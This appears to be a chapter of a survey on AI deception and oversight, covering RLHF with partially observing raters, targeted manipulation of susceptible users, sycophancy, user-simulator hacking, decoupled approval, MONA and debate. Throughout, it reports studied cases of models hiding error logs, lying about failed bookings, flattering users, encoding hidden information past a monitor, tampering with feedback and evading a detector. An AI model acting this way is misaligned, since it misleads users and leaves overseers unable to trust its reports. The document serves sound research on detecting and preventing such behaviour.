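*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception by three conditions. One agent intends to influence another's decision, the other has a false belief, and the first doesn't share that belief. The disguised computer meets all three if the user believes the display, even though the assistant wants what she wants. The short summary of the manual doesn't, because everything she believes after reading it is true. So a shared goal doesn't rule out deception, and whether interference is deceptive depends partly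 on what the user knows about the assistant.

Whether withholding information is manipulation depends on the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from her, which would exclude an assistant that openly pursues her own goal. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. It seems better to ask whether she would endorse the influence. Most people would probably be glad of a filtered software list, but many would object to a fake computer, even one that gets them a better machine next time. This objection has no effect in the model unless the designer includes it in the reward.

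An observer can't tell helpful interference from harmful deception by looking at one missing entry. Checking many lists would help show whether the hidden versions were incompatible, but this requires access to what the assistant knew. The observer could also tell the user about the policy. The software filter works at least as well once she knows about it, whereas an assistant that hides failed installations to look competent gains little once she knows what its silence means. Another test is to give both sides an easy way to communicate, so that an assistant that shares her goal no longer needs to hide things to tell her what it knows or to learn what she wants. If it still hides things, that is suspicious but doesn't prove harmful deception, because it may still do better by simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes, as with the summary of the manual.

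Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the software list, the line "three incompatible versions hidden" and a button to show them would keep the benefit of the filter without misleading anyone.

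## Chatbots trained on human approval

In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the human actually gets, even if she can't see it. Developers who train chatbots can't measure this, so they often use people's ratings instead. A chatbot trained this way is rewarded for doing what people want, but also for anything else that raises the ratings.

### The person as a rating process

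Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of reward modelling in which people usually compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. A reward model trained on these choices then scores outputs in place of the raters.

The theory behind this includes a human model. If G(s) is the total value to the rater of everything that happens in an episode s, she prefers s to another episode s′ with probability

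σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to two options, and β is again her degree of rationality. With β = 1, she picks an episode that is better by 2 about 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, a designer can infer G from these frequencies, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

The rater is a fixed process that turns episodes into choices. She doesn't learn how the chatbot behaves or use her ratings to get something from it later.

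Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that this also assumes she sees the whole episode. Someone who rates an answer based on a web search usually hasn't seen the pages that the chatbot read. In their model, she sees only some observations o, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares expected values:

σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

If the developers still fit the reward model as if she had seen everything, training maximises how good an episode looks to her.

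### A log with the errors left out

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant has to install CUDA on a user's machine, and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid an error or never tried to install it.

Suppose the installation works half the time and is then worth 6. A failure costs 4 if the user sees the error and 6 if she finds out later, and not trying is worth 0. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid an error, so she values silence at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. On average, the three options come out like this:

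| What the assistant does | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, because silent logs get better ratings than error messages. This happens even if the assistant knows nothing about her beliefs. Hiding errors stops earning better ratings only when she puts the chance of a hidden error above two thirds.

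The result depends on her suspicion staying at 10%. If the assistant always tries and always hides errors, a silent log always means failure. A rater who knew this would value hiding errors at 0 and showing them at 1. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback without seeing anything. The problem therefore comes partly from what she can't see and partly from her outdated belief about the assistant. Real raters' beliefs would probably be outdated too, since the policy changes throughout training.

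### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training on such ratings can go wrong. For each episode, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater overrates it, or zero if she doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which she underrates it. They then compare a policy with the one that is really best:

- It shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater.
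- It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and it is really worse.

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation. This definition counts only effects, so it applies whether or not the assistant intends to mislead anyone.

Overjustification is less obviously a problem, because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

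In their software version, the assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The log shows nothing when this succeeds, unless the assistant chooses a verbose option that prints a long report. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 6, or 5 with the long report, which the user finds annoying. If an empty log makes the rater 70% sure that NumPy is installed, she values the result at 4.2, so training favours the long report. If it makes her 90% sure, she values the result at 5.4, and training favours the quiet installation. But skipping the installation also leaves the log empty, so if installing carried even a small risk of a visible error, skipping would get a better rating than installing quietly. Training could then leave the more trusting rater without NumPy.

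Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which the observations are deterministic and training picks a policy that is really worse than the best one. The reason is that

average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − real value

If a policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower real value, its apparent value minus its real value is larger. Overestimation must therefore be higher, or underestimation lower, than under the best policy.

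A designer who knew what the rater could see and what she would infer from it could correct for this. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In some cases, no amount of data is enough. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so it's impossible to tell from the rater's choices whether she values the two differently. A reward model that scores suppressing errors much higher would fit the data just as well.

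The correction also requires a model of each rater's beliefs, which can differ. It may be more practical to pay for full inspections of some episodes, or to find a way for raters to question the system about what they didn't see.

### Raters with a time limit

A rater may have access to everything but not have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with real people. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

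| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

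The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after RLHF. They tried at least as hard as before, and spent slightly longer on the programs. The question-answering model had become better at making up convincing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programs had become harder to read and passed the raters' own tests even when incorrect.

The programming result is the least surprising of the three. Wen and colleagues had found that the students mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the raters quite well but didn't penalize most bugs. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

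Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The incentive still applies to stronger models, whose work can be harder to check.

### Singling out the users who reward harm

Wen and colleagues' models knew nothing about who would judge them, so they could only learn tricks that worked on raters in general. A chatbot that learns from its own users can also adapt to each one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In each round, they collected conversations, trained the chatbot on the most positive and most negative ones, and started again. They used four tasks:

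| Task | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as drug use or theft | Encourages it |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, which fails out of sight | Says that it succeeded, or talks the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, decides, and then rates | Leaves out the drawbacks to sway the decision |
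| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their opinion | Agrees strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first. It learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds, although the method included no search for it. Its answers varied at random, and training reinforced whatever got good ratings. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior.

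In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with only a small share of such users, and described them in the chatbot's background information as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background information didn't call them gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

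To see why 2% is enough, suppose susceptible users approve of harmful answers 90% of the time and good answers 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of harmful answers 10% of the time and good answers 80% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers for everyone | 11.6% |
| Good answers for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful answers for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

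If the chatbot can't tell users apart, it gets the most approval by giving everyone good answers. If it can, targeting the 2% raises its overall approval slightly without lowering it among the rest. A company that tracked average satisfaction would see a small improvement.

The chatbot could often win users' approval without changing what they wanted. In the therapy and politics tasks, it took advantage of users whose approval was already a poor guide to what was good for them, and when it lied about a booking, it took advantage of users who couldn't see what had happened. A design that only prevents a system from changing its users' preferences, like some proposed for recommender systems, would not have stopped this. It might have helped where the chatbot talked users out of a trip or into something harmful.

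Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when this data made up 75% of the total. The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried versions of this with a general prompt, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and the removed conversations used as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination, and the filter was worse at catching this.

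Ordinary tests also often missed the problem. Even the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. When made to write out its reasoning, a chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as being in the user's interest.

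No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected problems. They call the feedback in the advice task unrealistic. The finding about the 2% is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that a few real users reward harmful answers and are identifiable from the conversation. The experiment can't show how reliably real users can be identified this way.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

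OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

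The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users who tested the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the model treated some users worse than others, so the episode supports Williams and colleagues' general concern but not their finding about targeting.

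### Users played by a language model

Letting a chatbot practise on real people is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so developers often train it with simulated users. The user is then part of the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict what will happen after an agent acts. In its framework, a user's reply is one possible output of the transition function, alongside a web page, a terminal message or another program's response.

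An agent can learn to exploit such a user even if the user doesn't give the ratings. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with a reward that depended only on whether the company's database ended up in the right state. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers. In one experiment, they changed its temperature, which controls how much a language model's output varies. The customers were very predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0.

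The agent trained with predictable customers earned more reward, and earned it sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, with a different model, GPT-4.1, playing the customers. On the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with predictable customers peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, even though its training reward stayed high and its score with DeepSeek's customers stayed high throughout. The score of the agent trained with varied customers held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent's score.

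Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking, and suggest that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. They don't identify the phrases, so the agent may instead have become too used to one kind of customer. In either case, a developer who tested the agent only with its training simulator would have missed the decline. Similarly, the learner in Littman's soccer game looked excellent until its opponent changed.

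More realistic simulators might help, but they are difficult to build. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary chatbots playing users stick to the task but write unusually polished and complete messages. Models trained on real users' messages sound natural but tend to drift off task or stop early. Gul and colleagues built a simulator, UserLM-2.0, to stay on task and sound natural. They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of what the user was supposed to want, avoided basic errors such as repetition, and fooled at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

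Simulators can game their own training too. When Gul and colleagues rewarded their simulator for fooling a fixed detector, it got the maximum score within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They solved this by retraining the detector every 25 steps. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which of two replies came from the real user. They capped the reward because, without a cap, their simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. Even with the cap, people comparing chat replies picked the simulator's over the real user's 57% of the time.

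These projects measure whether a simulated user sounds like a real one and has similar goals, but not whether it would be swayed by the same flattery or notice the same omissions. A chatbot trained with a simulator that passes every test could still learn the wrong limits on what real people will accept.

### Rating an action that the agent didn't take

Better raters and simulators reduce the errors that an agent can exploit. Another approach is to change the training so that the agent isn't rewarded for influencing the rater. Uesato and colleagues proposed one such method, decoupled approval, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

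The overseer rates how good an action would be, including its later effects, so the agent only has to maximise the rating for its current step. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training uses only the rated action, making it more or less likely.

Suppose an agent can do its job, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating comes next, which she rates at 0. If she rates the action that the agent has just taken, pressing the button gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupling, let q be the probability that the agent presses the button. The average ratings are then

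- working: 1 + 10q
- pressing the button: 0 + 10q

The button raises both by the same amount, so working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent presses it.

This relies on the influence affecting all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, and mention actions that raise the ratings of only those same actions. Suppose the agent has a flattering speech instead of a button, and the speech adds 10 to the overseer's rating of flattery and nothing to her rating of work. If the agent uses flattery a fraction q of the time, flattery's average rating is 10q and work's is 1, so training favours flattery once q exceeds 10%. This is a serious limitation when the overseer is a person, because persuasion usually changes her opinion of some actions more than others.

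The experiments used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The table shows most of the results for one task. "Tampering" means the feedback was off by more than 10 at some point in the episode.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
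| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Standard, with feedback that the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy gradient agents used a version of PPO, the standard algorithm from the Minecraft experiments. The 6% in the last row presumably reflects accidental bumps, since the agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came from replacing future rewards with approval of the current action. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

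The detector caught nearly every case of tampering when tested on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval depends on accurate ratings of actions the agent never takes. The overseer has to imagine where each action would lead, which is harder than judging a result. In the experiment, a program that had learned from the true rewards gave the ratings. Training took about 100 million steps, too many for a person to rate.

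### Approving plans one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related method for language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses each action to maximise

reward for this step + expected later rewards

A MONA agent maximises

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

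The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful a step will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a programming agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. The overseer gives a reward of 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.5 for trivial ones. The code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time, and passing earns 1. An ordinary agent averages 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 with thorough tests and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 with trivial ones, so it writes trivial tests. A MONA agent compares only 0.8 with 0.5 when it writes the tests, so it writes thorough ones. If the overseer couldn't tell the two kinds of test apart, the MONA agent would have no reason to prefer either.

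Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code, much as in the example. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. In the second, the same model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor checked that the rewritten version didn't mention the applicant's nationality. The model learned to pass on the nationality in coded form under ordinary training but not under MONA. In the third, an agent in a gridworld could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and it learned to do this only under ordinary training.

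The method also worked with fairly noisy forecasts. But when the overseer's approval depended on how things had turned out, the agent could again learn to game its reward over several steps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, using Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive. In the booking and advice tasks, the agent would therefore have no reason to influence a user now to get a better rating several messages later. It would still have an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad step sound promising.

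The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would have discouraged it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks from strategies that people couldn't follow were still limited.

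MONA also doesn't prevent single-step sycophancy. If a user prefers an answer that agrees with her, the chatbot is rewarded for it immediately, without planning ahead. Decoupling wouldn't help much either, because she would probably rate an agreeable answer just as highly if the chatbot had only proposed it.

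## Debate: the human as judge

A chatbot trained on ratings gets higher ratings by hiding its mistakes from the rater, and nobody else in the formal model has a reason to expose them. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second AI system with a reason to expose them. In debate, two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge picks the winner, who gets the reward. Developers would train both systems on many such debates, hoping that honest arguments win.

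Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to keep the climate healthy for the next 100 years. Developers can't wait a century to see whether an answer was right before rewarding the system that gave it. In a debate, they can give the reward as soon as the judge has heard both sides.

### The verdict in the diagram

In Everitt and colleagues' causal influence diagram of debate, the human isn't a player, because her judgement, J, is neither a decision nor a utility. But she isn't a bystander either. If Aᵢᵏ is the i-th statement by system k and Rᵏ is that system's reward, each system's statements can affect its reward only through her:

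A₁¹ → J → R¹ and A₁² → J → R²

If one debater's policy stays fixed, the other faces a one-agent problem whose diagram has a path from its statements through the judge's verdict to its reward. By the rule from the gridworld section, the diagram permits an incentive to control the verdict, and the debaters have that incentive because the verdict alone determines their reward. Unlike in an assistance game, the reward doesn't depend directly on what the human wants, so the truth of an answer matters to the debaters only if it affects the verdict.

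The hope is that the two incentives work against each other. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability σ(e + h − w). Here σ is the function from the rating model, e is the strength of the real evidence, and h and w are the effects of any manipulation used for the right and the wrong answer. Let e be 2, and let h and w each be at most 3.

| Who argues | Tricks for the right answer (h) | Tricks for the wrong answer (w) | Chance that she picks the right answer |
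|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, for the wrong answer | 0 | 3 | 27% |
| Two debaters with equally good tricks | 3 | 3 | 88% |
| Two debaters, but the tricks only work for the wrong answer | 0 | 3 | 27% |

In the second row, the debaters' manipulation cancels out, but each debater still does better by manipulating, whatever the other does. In the last row, the second debater doesn't help. This could happen if the wrong answer is simple and comforting and the right one takes an hour to explain.

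An early theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), lists other ways rivalry could fail. A debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try to bribe or threaten her. A debater that expects to lose might make the discussion as complicated as possible, so that the outcome depends more on luck. The debaters have a reason to oppose each other only if one's gain is the other's loss. If both are rewarded when both answers look good, each does best by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes.

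### Following one disagreement to the end

A judge may be unable to assess a whole answer but still able to settle one small disagreement about it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate in which one system has written a large change to a program and the other reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
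2. The coder traces the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, where the function calls a software library that doesn't behave as the coder claims.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
6. The judge looks up which version the live system runs, and decides.

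This debate is recursive because each reply breaks the disputed claim into smaller claims, and the debate continues with one of those. The judge never has to understand the rest of the code. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, she checks only one of the million claims at the bottom.

If the reviewer disputes a correct step at any level, the coder wins, even if the code has a serious bug elsewhere.

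### Human judgement as an oracle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally (summarised in Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it took. Complexity theorists generally believe that this includes far more questions than the judge could answer alone or by checking a written proof.

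The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a flaw, and that the judge gets the last, small claim right. It therefore shows what debate could do for a judge who lacks time, but not for one who is biased or easily charmed.

Later work represents human judgement as an oracle, a function O that answers each question with 0 or 1. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, a procedure M stands for a plan or a set of instructions in ordinary language. M can send the oracle any question and get the answer in a single step. The right answer to the overall question is defined as the one M reaches when it can consult the oracle as often as required. A good protocol reaches the same answer with far fewer consultations.

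The guarantee is therefore that a short debate gives the same answer as a very long consultation of human judgement, not that the answer is true. If people would consistently misjudge one step of a medical argument, the conclusion that follows from their mistake is correct by the theory's standard.

An oracle is also one of the simplest possible models of a person. It is part of the environment and gives one fixed answer to each question. The debaters choose which question reaches it, but they can't flatter it, tire it out or change its answer by rewording the question. So although the diagram permits an incentive to influence the judge, the oracle model leaves the debaters few ways to do it.

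Some versions let the oracle be inconsistent. Holland, Zhu and Xue (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026) use an oracle that answers each question at random. The probabilities are fixed for each question, and each answer is drawn independently, as if each query went to a different person. They also show that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate conveys to the judge.

A designer can easily deal with random errors by repeating the question. If people get a question right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time. But if people are systematically mistaken and only 40% get it right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A debater that learns which questions people tend to get wrong has a reason to steer the argument towards them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester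 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and others showed this year that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and others suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy, since people with different backgrounds may not make the same mistakes.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters also have limited computing power, and Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard to check that its opponent can't tell which one is false, even if it knows the argument is wrong. This is called an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

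Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false claim. One step is flawed, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Under the original rules, Bob has to choose a step to dispute. He has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one, so Alice wins 99% of the time.

An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided this by not using recursion. The debater has to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. In the software example, this means explaining in advance how and why every piece of the code works, which removes much of the benefit of focusing on one disagreement.

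Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in 2025, keeps the recursion but changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until it reaches one that a human can judge.

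Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the 100-step example, he can give every step a probability of 99%. Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. But they don't support her conclusion, since if the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using little more computation than she does.

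However, Bob can use the same reply against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps are correct. He still gives each one 99%, and if she proves that one of them is certain, she has corrected him by only one percentage point, so her conclusion still looks doubtful. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that meet a stability condition, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A programmer could meet it with so many overlapping tests that the code very probably works, even if there is some doubt about each test.

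If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable but true argument from an obfuscated one. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

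The guarantee has two other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a false claim on a few of them. Bob's winning policy also depends on how Alice argues, so a Bob trained against one Alice may need more training when her policy changes.

### Checking a few papers out of 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes both of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for the debate to continue with.

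In their example, an AI system has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is acceptable if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it, so it needs at least 50. If the assumption is in fact unacceptable, at most 49 papers really support it, and any others that Alice lists are false. Bob can pick a paper at random from her list:

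| Papers that Alice says support her | False ones on her list, if her claim is wrong | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| 60 | At least 11 | At least 18% |
| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% |

With 66 papers, Bob only needs to check a few to have a good chance of catching Alice. With 50, he might have to check all of them, because a single error would overturn the majority. He can object that the 50-paper argument is too sensitive, so she has to choose arguments that leave a margin for error.

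Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, borrowed from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. They prove that Bob can always choose subclaims so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. In the first row, ρ is about 4. Once Bob picks a false subclaim, Alice has to defend it with another argument, which must also contain something false, and so on until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

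After d levels, Bob's chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions, each needing one human judgement, are enough to catch her with 95% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is each player's best policy whatever the other does. This also holds for every question. Honesty's dominance should make training easier, since neither debater has to keep adjusting to the other to play well.

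However, the new protocol doesn't extend the range of arguments that debate can handle. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100, so Bob can do no better than picking steps at random. Li and colleagues think people should distrust such arguments anyway if each step relies on a rough human judgement. That seems right for social science, but a long mathematical proof also has this form and can be sound.

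They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on any given question if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. The theory began by treating the human as an oracle in order to study the debaters. This result suggests that the theory can't go much further without assumptions about how people judge, for example about how their answers to related questions fit together.

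### What happens to people's answers

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people, using 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true statement and one that was false but plausible. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each participant chose a statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In the comparison group, a single copy argued for one statement, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, and the participant could ask it questions.

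The study analysed the judgements of 507 people, but the main comparison involves only 172 of them:

| What people saw | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. This helps rule out that people were just guessing again. Because the group started below 50%, new guesses would have tended to raise its accuracy, but people would have switched in both directions at similar rates. With the single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

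The comparison between the two groups is weaker. Their final scores differ by about 9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size, and the debate group had more room to improve. It would take a larger study to confirm that debate leaves people better informed than a single adviser does.

The adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate, while the debate group's average rose from 58 to 68. A chatbot trained on the approval of people like these would be rewarded for persuading them of either statement.

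Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, explain why a single adviser is hard to judge. In their experiments, judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see. When an adviser mentions no evidence against its answer, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the adviser is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up any such evidence. Human judges gave the wrong answer 161 times out of 953. When they erred after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, mostly by choosing poor quotations.

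The format of a debate also affects whether it helps the judge. Parrish and others found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same set of questions and found that debate did help. Its judges could question the debaters and continue until they were ready to decide. They also couldn't read any of the text themselves, so they had more to gain from what the debaters told them about it.

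In the new study, people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time after a debate. A debater that scored 1 for each win would average 0.58 when arguing for the truth and 0.42 when arguing for the falsehood. That gives it some reason to argue for the truth when it can choose, but it would do better defending the falsehood if it found a trick that raised its average score there by more than 0.16.

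Selecting or combining judgements can produce more accurate answers from the same judges. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements in which people were at least 75% confident, accuracy rose from 61% to 74% in a larger pool of participants. They also put people who had seen the same debate into groups of three and counted the majority's answer. These groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

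These results come from debaters that nobody had trained to win. A system trained on thousands of verdicts might learn what makes people confident, and the confidence filter would then select the judgements that the system had influenced most.

### AI systems as judges

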